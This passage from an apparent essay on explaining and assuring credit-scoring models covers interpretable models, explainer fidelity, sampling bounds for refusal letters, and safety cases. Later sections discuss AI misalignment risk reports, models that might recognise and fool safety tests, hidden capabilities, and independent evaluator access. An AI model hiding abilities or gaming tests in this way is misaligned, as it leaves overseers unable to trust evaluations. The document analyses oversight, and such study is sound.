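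| SS1/23 | The bank and a named senior manager | The PRA | Use of models by a bank within its scope | Effective management of model risk | Supervisory action, and possibly a personal fine |

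## Should operators be limited to models they can fully describe?

Few of these duties stop a lender from using a model that nobody can fully describe. Most require the lender to describe the model accurately or be liable for the consequences. Some critics would go further and limit high-stakes decisions to interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. The lender would have to give up its network, but the new model would be its own explanation, so the two could not differ.

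### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this restriction. Rudin argues that an explanation that always matched the model would itself be the model, so the lender wouldn't need the original. Any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the network for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for one in ten, and applicants can't tell whether it is wrong for them.

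Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can mislead, because it may produce them from different inputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions. If the second model served as the explanation, it would attribute a prediction to the person's race, which the original model did not use.

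Rudin's argument proves slightly less than she says. The statement "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a network without describing all of it. A short explanation must therefore be wrong or incomplete, and an incomplete one may also fit other models. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change for one person may not be the smallest for another.

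COMPAS, the tool that scored Eric Loomis, is her main example of needless complexity. It uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The shorter list also leaves less room for clerical error. If staff enter each COMPAS factor wrongly 1% of the time, nearly three-quarters of the surveys will contain a mistake.

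An operator can't fully describe even a simple model if its formula is secret. Rudin thinks people could probably understand COMPAS if its developer published the formula. A lender that licensed a simple credit model without seeing the formula would still depend on the vendor's description.

Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performed equally well, and selling one in such cases might count as false advertising. She names credit scoring as a possible target of this rule, which would force the lender to replace its network if such a model existed. The weaker rule would let the lender keep its network, but like anyone introducing a black box, it would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

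### How much accuracy would the lender lose?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful inputs such as credit records. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, she found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance much more by reading the results, correcting errors they found in the data and rerunning the analysis.

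Much of the recent evidence concerns generalised additive models. These give each input its own curve, read a number off each curve and add the numbers up. Some versions also include selected pairs of inputs:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The first sum could represent the credit model that adds separate penalties for a missed payment and for high card balances, and the second could represent the model that penalises only the combination. Anyone with the graphs can see which model they have.

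*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. It concluded that there is "no strict trade-off", which still allows additive models to perform worse on some datasets. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) tested a popular additive model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), on six datasets. With terms for pairs of features, the EBM matched or beat XGBoost at its default settings on four of them. It did worse on wine quality and on bicycle rentals, where its typical error was 49 against 41 for XGBoost. Joint effects mattered a great deal for bicycle rentals, where the EBM's error rose to 100 without the pair terms.

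Koike did not tune these models, and tuning can change the result. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models on 51 datasets, including EBM, XGBoost and several neural networks. Individual models generally did best when the researchers tried many settings and combined the resulting versions. Tuned and combined this way, the best neural networks equalled or beat tree-based models such as XGBoost. A lender that compares an interpretable model with an untuned black box may therefore underestimate the accuracy it is giving up.

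The lender also can't look up which interpretable method to use and would have to try several. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable ranking among seven such methods on 79 classification datasets, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that search for very short models also took significantly longer to train.

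An additive model can still be too complicated to check. Koike argues that EBM's graphs are often so irregular that a practitioner can't compare them with what experts know. With forty inputs, the default settings would allow forty curves and 200 maps of input pairs. Koike's own model uses a limited number of smooth hills and valleys, each covering at most two inputs. With fifteen of them, its error on bicycle rentals was 66. A lender that wants a model its staff can review may therefore lose more accuracy than the usual comparisons suggest.

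### Where interpretable models fall short

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. Images are an example, since a single pixel means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains with images, but she believes researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

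This limit is probably harder to apply to language tasks. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between a black box and an interpretable model, whereas "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Leonelli would instead use the language model only to extract facts from documents. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by explicit probabilities, would then draw the conclusion from those facts. Experts would set up the network beforehand, and someone who disagreed with a decision could challenge a particular link in it.

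The lender could similarly have a language model read payslips and an interpretable credit model make the decision. Leonelli admits that nobody has solved the problem of turning language into variables. If the language model reads a monthly salary as an annual one, the credit model will refuse the applicant, even though its reasoning is clear. The proposal is conceptual so far, with no test of how often such errors happen.

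### A regulator who sees only a summary

Economists object to Rudin's stricter rule for a different reason, which is that a regulator may value accuracy too. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study this with a delegation game, in which a regulator sets limits and a more capable lender builds a model within them. Both want accurate predictions, but the regulator also has another goal, such as similar scores for different ethnic groups.

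The regulator cannot take in the whole model. It sees only a projection, which is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables. The game then has two steps:

1. The regulator chooses the weights that this regression must produce.
2. The lender builds the most accurate model it can whose projection has those weights.

Many models have the same projection, so the lender still has a lot of freedom. Blattner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it will choose

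$$\hat{f}(x) = x_S^\top \beta^P + r^A(x)$$

where $x_S$ are the chosen variables and $\beta^P$ the regulator's weights. The last term, $r^A(x)$, is what remains of the lender's favourite model after removing the part those variables explain. The regulator controls the first term completely and the second not at all.

For example, suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's past defaults and ability to borrow against a home. The ability to borrow against a home is a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a recession. A regulator worried about recessions wants it to count against applicants, while the lender weighs it by its average effect. If the projection covers only past defaults, the lender can treat the ability to borrow against a home however it likes.

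The choice of variables therefore matters. An agnostic explainer uses the variables that capture as much as possible of the model's overall behaviour, as many existing tools aim to do, while a targeted explainer uses those that best capture the disagreement between lender and regulator. If the disagreement is over ethnic gaps, the targeted explainer uses the variables that best predict ethnicity, even if others predict default better.

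Limiting the lender to a simple, fully transparent model can still be the better policy. Let $f^A$ be the lender's ideal model and $f^P$ the regulator's. If the two disagree about the right scores, the regulator does better with a complex model and an explainer only when

$$\min_\beta \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^A(x) - f^P(x) - x_S^\top\beta)^2\bigr] < \min_\beta \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^P(x) - x_T^\top\beta)^2\bigr]$$

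The left side is the part of the disagreement that the explainer's variables $x_S$ miss. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal that a simple model using variables $x_T$ cannot reproduce. Suppose the simple model misses 4 units of the ideal and the disagreement is 10 units. If the explainer captures 7 of the 10, 3 remain and the complex model is better. If the explainer captures only 5, 5 remain and the regulator should insist on the simple model.

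Rudin could accept this theorem and still disagree about policy. If a good interpretable model loses almost nothing, the right side is close to zero, and even a small hidden disagreement justifies full transparency.

### The test on credit card data

Blattner and colleagues tried this on a sample of about 300,000 American credit files from people who opened a credit card in 2012. They trained an XGBoost model with 518 variables on 80% of the files to predict repayment over two years, and tested it on the rest. Their hypothetical regulator disliked differences in average scores between minority and other applicants, and its explainers used five variables. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repayment.

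| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

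The targeted explainer eliminated the approval gap and raised the prediction error by about 10%. The regulator's simple model also removed most of the gap, but it raised the error by 22%. Blattner and colleagues write in their introduction that a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but their results table shows that 1.0 point remained.

The targeted explainer's near-perfect result also depends on the 85% threshold. Average scores still differed by 4.0 points, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model, so the approval gap might return for a lender that uses a different threshold.

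In a second test, the regulator cared only about recessions. Blattner and colleagues assumed that one group of borrowers, modelled on 50,000 rejected applicants, would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. Complex models with either explainer again beat the simple ones, but the regulator's choice of explainer made little difference.

The experiment is good evidence against very simple models, but it hardly tests Rudin's proposal. Its simple models were linear formulas with five variables, or at most twenty in the extra checks. In the same paper, a logistic regression, apparently on all 518 variables, was nearly as accurate as XGBoost. Given one person who repaid and one who defaulted, the regression ranked them correctly 86.3% of the time and XGBoost 86.7%. A formula with 518 terms is hard to read, but the lender could use it to work out exactly how any change in the inputs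 would affect the prediction. An additive model with thirty or forty inputs would have been a fairer comparison.

Based on the current results, Blattner and colleagues would let the lender keep its network as long as a regulator sets how the network's scores relate to a few variables linked to a known concern.

### Behaviour nobody is looking for

A targeted explainer works only if the regulator knows what to target. The agnostic explainer has the same problem, because the regulator still has to specify the weights, which requires knowing what its ideal model looks like.

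One of the vendor's two candidate networks is much harsher on young applicants with little borrowing history. A regulator concerned about ethnicity might choose variables such as average card limit and fix their weights. Both networks can pass the regulator's check if the harsh treatment of young people lies outside the projection, because it is then part of $r^A(x)$, which the lender controls. The lender may never have noticed the pattern either.

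It is also unclear why the regulator should use a projection at all. Calculating one requires the model's scores for a large sample of applicants. With those scores and the applicants' estimated ethnicity, the regulator could compare approval rates directly and report the gap as a single number that anyone can understand. Bordt and colleagues' argument for testing decisions instead of explanations seems to apply here too. But direct tests share the main weakness of projections, because they reveal an age gap only if someone thinks to compare young applicants with older ones.

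Reading a model can reveal problems nobody had listed. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's illness. She believes an interpretable model, or even an explanation, would have exposed this. A loan officer who sees on a graph that predicted risk falls between the fourth and sixth missed payment will know something is wrong, without having planned a test for it.

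This is probably the best argument for interpretable models, but it has limits. The officer may miss the odd curve among 240 graphs. The graphs also show how the model treats an input, but they don't show how many minority applicants the lender refuses or whether its applicants resemble the vendor's past borrowers. So an interpretable model still needs testing on the people it will affect.

### Are explanation requirements worth having?

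In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) criticize laws that settle for explanations of black boxes. A separate procedure produces these explanations after the decision and often fails to identify the actual reasons, and several different explanations can fit the same decision. They call the methods "insincere-by-design" and argue that such explanations often can't help people decide what to do next, understand why they were refused or judge whether anyone deserves blame.

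The first complaint is well founded for SHAP, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that its values can be no better than guessing at predicting the effect of a change. It is weaker against a statement that the lender has checked by rerunning the network. The complaint about blame seems slightly misdirected. A refused applicant would presumably blame the people who chose the model, and their emails and test results would be better evidence of their motives than any account of the network.

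The critique also applies more to the methods than to the laws, because an insincere explanation can already breach both the GDPR and American credit rules. If the lender can't produce a true explanation for its network, that is a reason to change the network rather than abolish the duty to explain.

Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models where they are suitable, but accept that some will be less accurate, including in medicine. They want people to choose openly between accuracy and interpretability instead of pretending that an explanation removes the need to choose. A hospital might reasonably decide that an opaque tool saves enough lives to be worth using. The lender has less freedom, because it owes refused applicants reasons whichever model it uses.

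### Simplifications with known limits

Sullivan's comparison with the gas law suggests a more lenient standard, under which readers can still gain understanding from a distorted account if they know its limits. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes a related "approximation dilemma", in which an explanation has to be simple enough for its audience without losing the model's essential features.

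On this view, the lender could keep both the network and the SHAP summaries if it found out where the summaries fail. It might tell its risk department, for example, that the summaries predict the effect of lower card balances to within two percentage points for salaried applicants but should not be used for self-employed ones. Staff could then learn a good deal from the summaries even though they are imperfect.

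Someone first has to find the limits, however. Physicists know when the gas law fails because they have measured gases at many pressures. The lender would have to run the network on many kinds of applicants, and could still warn only about the failures it found. A general warning would not help an applicant much either, because they need to know whether their own letter is right about them. The idealisation view therefore seems sound for trained staff but too lenient for refusal letters, unless the lender checks each letter against the network.

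### What the lender should choose

The lender should begin with Rudin's weaker rule and ask the vendor to train a good interpretable model on the same data. If the vendor refuses, the lender can train one on its own borrowers. Suppose each model would approve 16,000 applicants a year, with 5.0% defaulting under the network and 5.2% under the interpretable model. At $5,000 per default, the 32 extra defaults cost $160,000. The lender might well spend that much on testing the network and checking its letters, so it should probably switch to the interpretable model.

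If the difference were a full percentage point, the cost would be $800,000, and the less accurate model would presumably also turn away more people who would have repaid. The network would then be easier to justify, with the kind of monitoring and circuit breakers that supervisors have considered for complex models. But the lender won't know which of these situations it is in until somebody trains the alternative, and it can't find out from the model card or the SHAP summaries.

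## What assurance should operators give about behaviour the explanation misses?

A lender that keeps its network has to decide what to promise about behaviour that its model card, probe report and SHAP summaries miss. An interpretable model would need testing too. With either model, the lender can offer assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements about its behaviour, made by someone who must answer for any that are wrong.

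### Six possible duties

The table lists six duties that a law or contract could impose, starting with the least demanding.

| Duty | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State what the explanation does not support | Readers conclude more than the evidence justifies | Some drafting, and perhaps lost sales for the vendor |
| Publish fidelity with its test population | The explanation fits some people badly | A separate test for each group |
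| Tie documents to a model version | The documents describe an earlier model | Record-keeping and slower updates |
| Test the deployed model on the questions people rely on | A true explanation suggests a false answer | Staff who can frame the questions |
| Monitor outcomes and reopen past decisions | Problems appear that nobody tested for | Stored records, repeat reviews and reversed decisions |
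| Guarantee a remedy whatever the cause | Someone suffers a loss and cannot prove that anyone was at fault | Compensation, even for blameless mistakes |

Stating an explanation's limits takes little effort, as the corrected wordings for the vendor's card and probe report show, but it helps only readers who can act on those limits. The lender's compliance staff could run the missing test, but an applicant who learns that fixing the listed problems may not be enough still does not know what would be enough.

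An explanation's overall fidelity can be high even if it often fails for one group of people. Suppose the vendor's linear formula and its network reach the same decision for 95% of 10,000 applicants. If they agree on 98% of the 9,000 salaried applicants, they agree on only 68% of the 1,000 self-employed ones. The vendor should therefore publish a fidelity figure for each group and say where the test applicants came from.

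The operator should also name the measure it used, because some measures hardly test the explanation. One common type changes the inputs the explanation ranks highest and records how far the output moves. Rawal and colleagues point out that, with the right choice of changes, this reproduces SHAP's own calculation, so SHAP gets a perfect score. Other measures compare the explanation's ranking with the weights of a linear model, so an explanation that ranks the first input above the second scores the same whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.3.

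Explanation software often tests a model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. A dishonest vendor could exploit this by building a model that discriminates among real applicants but not among the artificial ones. The software then produces a false explanation, which some measures rate highly. Rawal and colleagues report that their check, which uses only real cases, caught this trick every time. Anyone who publishes a fidelity figure should therefore state whether the test used real applicants.

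The lender could tie its documents to a version by giving each release an identifier that covers the network, the threshold, the comparison profile and the list of standard phrases, since a change to any of them can change a letter. The card, the fidelity figures and the letters would carry the identifier. After the vendor's spring update, the lender's software would hold back refusal letters until someone had repeated the tests. Regulation B generally gives American lenders 30 days to notify an applicant, so the delay would have to be short.

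Even with better descriptions, readers must infer what the model would do. Direct tests of the kind Bilodeau and colleagues recommend can show them, using little computing time. If the lender refuses 4,000 people a year and each run takes a thousandth of a second, the validator's 821 runs per applicant take less than an hour in total. Working out what people rely on is harder, because applicants, compliance staff and buyers each need a different test. Like targeted explainers, these tests reveal only the problems someone thought to look for.

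Monitoring can catch some of those problems later. If complaints in October show that the software has used a wrong phrase since March, the lender can rerun every refusal from those months, correct the letters and reconsider anyone the error affected. To do this, it needs the original data and the version of the model used at the time. Regulation B makes lenders keep most consumer applications for 25 months, but it does not clearly require them to keep old versions of a model.

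To learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid, the lender could approve a random sample of applicants just above the threshold. If it approved 200 and 12% defaulted at a loss of $5,000 each, the defaults would cost it $120,000, though interest from the other borrowers would offset part of that. The 24 people who defaulted would also be worse off, so the lender should probably keep the sample and the loans small.

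Under a guarantee, the lender might pay $200 and reconsider the application whenever a letter turned out to be wrong, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The applicant would not have to prove carelessness. But the lender would have a reason not to look for mistakes, because each one it found would cost it money and applicants rarely find them on their own. A guarantee therefore works well only if someone other than the lender checks the letters.

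It seems reasonable to expect every operator to state the limits of its explanations, keep its documents up to date and test the claims it makes to individuals. Publishing how closely an explanation matches the model matters less if the lender tests each letter anyway. Reopening old decisions is worth the expense where a mistake can deprive someone of a loan or a job, or harm their health, but not for a model that recommends films.

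### How much a clean sample proves

Some checks need a person to read the letter and judge whether "insufficient income" fairly describes the input that raised the applicant's risk. Because this is slow, the lender would check only a sample of letters.

Suppose a national lender uses the same network and sends out a million refusal letters. A reviewer picks 3,000 at random, reruns the network to find out what drove each refusal, and finds no mismatch between the stated and tested reasons. If the true mismatch rate is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ letters is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

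$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 letters the bound is about 0.1%, which is a good result but still allows up to 1,000 wrong letters in the million.

The result is much weaker for small groups. If seasonal workers make up 0.5% of these applicants, the sample contains only about 15 of them, and even if all 15 letters are clean, the upper bound for the group is about 18%. The million applicants include 5,000 seasonal workers, so about 900 could have received the wrong reasons. The lender could truthfully report an upper bound of 0.1% for all applicants while misinforming nearly one in five seasonal workers.

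Sampling the group separately solves this. If 299 letters to seasonal workers are all clean, the bound falls to 1%. At ten minutes a letter, that takes a reviewer about 50 hours. The reviewer would have to read nearly 60,000 letters, which would take about 10,000 hours, to get the same number of seasonal workers by sampling from everyone.

The more groups a reviewer checks, the more likely it is that at least one will look better than it is by chance. If the reviewer samples 299 letters from each of twenty groups, and 1% of the letters in every group are wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one group's sample will contain no wrong letters. To be 95% confident that all twenty bounds hold, the reviewer needs about 600 letters from each group. A group that nobody thought to name is still checked only through its share of the general sample.

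If the reviewer finds one mismatch in the original 3,000, the bound rises only to about 0.16%. The cause matters more than the new figure, because a single wrong entry in the list of phrases affects everyone given the same reason. The reviewer should also choose the letters, because if staff can pick them or correct them first, the sample is no longer evidence about the other letters.

These bounds apply only to the population the reviewer sampled. Suppose students make up 1% of applicants and 8% of their letters are wrong, while everyone else's are right. The overall error rate is 0.08%, which is within the bound. If the lender then advertises at universities and students become 20% of applicants, the rate rises to 1.6%, or 16,000 letters in a million, with no change to the model.

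After an update, the reviewer has no sample from the new version. The lender could run the same 3,000 applicants through the new network and have the reviewer reread only the letters whose stated or tested reasons changed. This would be much quicker than starting again, but it would still test the new network on last year's applicants.

### What a safety case adds to a model card

A safety case states that a system is safe enough for a particular use and sets out the argument for that conclusion, whereas a model card lists test results and mostly leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" that other safety-critical industries already use.

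The lender could write one for its refusal letters. The main claim might be that fewer than one letter in 1,000 is wrong, and fewer than one in 100 for any named group. It would rest on four smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The reasons come from the version now in use, as the matching identifiers show.
- Each stated reason raised this applicant's risk, as the lender confirmed by rerunning the network for every refusal.
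- The wording fits the reasons, according to the reviewer's samples.
- Staff would soon notice if any of this changed. To test this, the lender could plant some wrong letters and count how many staff catch before posting.

Writing out the argument makes missing steps easier to see. In a safety case, the vendor would have to write something like "The network treats ethnic groups alike because a linear probe at one layer could not identify them." Most readers would notice that the probe's failure to identify the groups does not establish that the network treats them alike.

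Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. One part deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It supports the latter with four further claims, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models and its tests of them. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

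Several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three checks would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three checks fail together only 2.7% of the time. If a model that recognises tests can fool all three, they could fail together close to 30% of the time. A safety case at least shows readers which claims depend on each other, but not the true probabilities.

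METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. It found that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

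Its review of the August report's section on misalignment reached a similar verdict. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

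The reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, the assurance will stop holding as they improve, even if the safeguards don't change. The lender's safety case could fail in the same way. Its letters might be accurate only because nearly all its applicants are salaried, and a reader who attributed that accuracy to the testing would not expect errors when self-employed people began to apply.

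OpenAI now uses safety cases too. In September it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to release. This improves on publishing a system card at launch, because the company has to make its argument before it decides. But a company that reviews its own argument has an interest in accepting it.

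### Who should check, and who should pay

A reviewer's access limits what they can find. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A reviewer who sees only a document can spot a weak argument or a miscounted survey, but not a test that the company ran and left out.

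In October, Anthropic gave a METR team much broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like". It also argues that evaluators need expertise and should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

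The first results show that access can help reviewers a lot, though little of what they see may reach the public. Drawing on extensive non-public data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, which is much broader than the categories it described in October. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

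Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

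Gyges wrote this criticism a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's findings answers part of it. METR has also rejected Anthropic's arguments in print, which is some evidence that it is not captured. The complaint about authority still stands, though. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave.

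Cotra (2026), drawing on work with METR, offers a partial solution in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the company, and can more easily spot an evaluator that is too friendly to the company. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, makes the related point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a second team can repeat a test, the first team's social ties to the company matter less.

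The lender's reviewer needs less access than METR does. To check the letters, the reviewer has to run the deployed network, draw a random sample, and see the record of updates and complaints, including tests that went badly, but doesn't need the vendor's code. The reviewer must understand credit as well as statistics, since someone who has never read a credit file won't know to check seasonal workers separately.

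Payment is more difficult, because a reviewer whom the lender chooses and pays will want to be hired again. It would be better for a regulator to choose the reviewer and bill the lender. A $50,000 review would cost $2.50 per application for a lender with 20,000 applicants a year. The regulator might choose badly, but it doesn't gain from a clean result the way the lender does. Professional standards would help too. OpenAI has supported two California bills, SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

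### Small lenders, box-ticking and secrets

Small operators have the best case against these duties, because the number of letters to sample hardly depends on an operator's size. A reviewer needs about 3,000 clean letters for a bound of 0.1%, whether the lender sends 100,000 letters or a million. The lender with 4,000 refusals a year would have to check most of them.

A lender that sends 4,000 letters a year doesn't need such a tight bound. If it accepts 1%, it needs to check at most 299 letters, and no more than about 40 of the year's letters are likely to be wrong. The million-letter lender would need a bound of 0.004% to have the same limit on wrong letters. Setting bounds by the number of wrong letters doesn't help the people who receive them, but it is a sensible way to decide where to spend money on checking. Lenders could also share the cost of testing the vendor's network and test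 their own thresholds and phrases separately.

Box-ticking is a real danger, as the largely unread entries on hospital software suggest. Cotra thinks that most of AI companies' claims about risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the usual alignment tests. An auditor who only checks a document for the right headings will miss both problems. Cotra would have outside investigators form their own hypotheses about what might be wrong and look for evidence, as scientists do.

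For the lender, this could mean leaving a quarter of the reviewer's time unplanned. A reviewer who notices odd refusals among people who recently moved house can then investigate, even though nobody had listed movers as a group. This approach depends on the reviewer's talent and leaves the lender less sure what it must do to pass. A fixed list of tests is fairer in that respect, so it seems best to have both.

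Trade secrets are a weaker objection for the vendor of a credit model than for a frontier laboratory. Mismatch rates and refusal rates by group reveal almost nothing about how the vendor built its network. With unlimited public access, a competitor could run the network millions of times and train a copy on its answers, but giving access to a named reviewer bound by confidentiality does not create that risk. When the evidence itself is sensitive, as with the material Anthropic redacted, the public has to trust the reviewer's judgement, which makes it more important that the company neither chose nor paid the reviewer.

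Operators can also fairly object that they can't test what a vendor withholds, such as its training data or unreported tests. Requiring the vendor to answer specific questions can partly address this. METR used an "assurance checklist" for this purpose when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading.

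The lender could, for example, ask its vendor whether the vendor compared refusal rates between ethnic groups, and what it found. The lender cannot check the answer, so it should put the answer in the contract, where a false one would have consequences. It would be unfair to blame the lender for not running a test that only the vendor could run. But the lender can still run its own comparison before it refuses anyone, and tell its regulator if the vendor will not answer.
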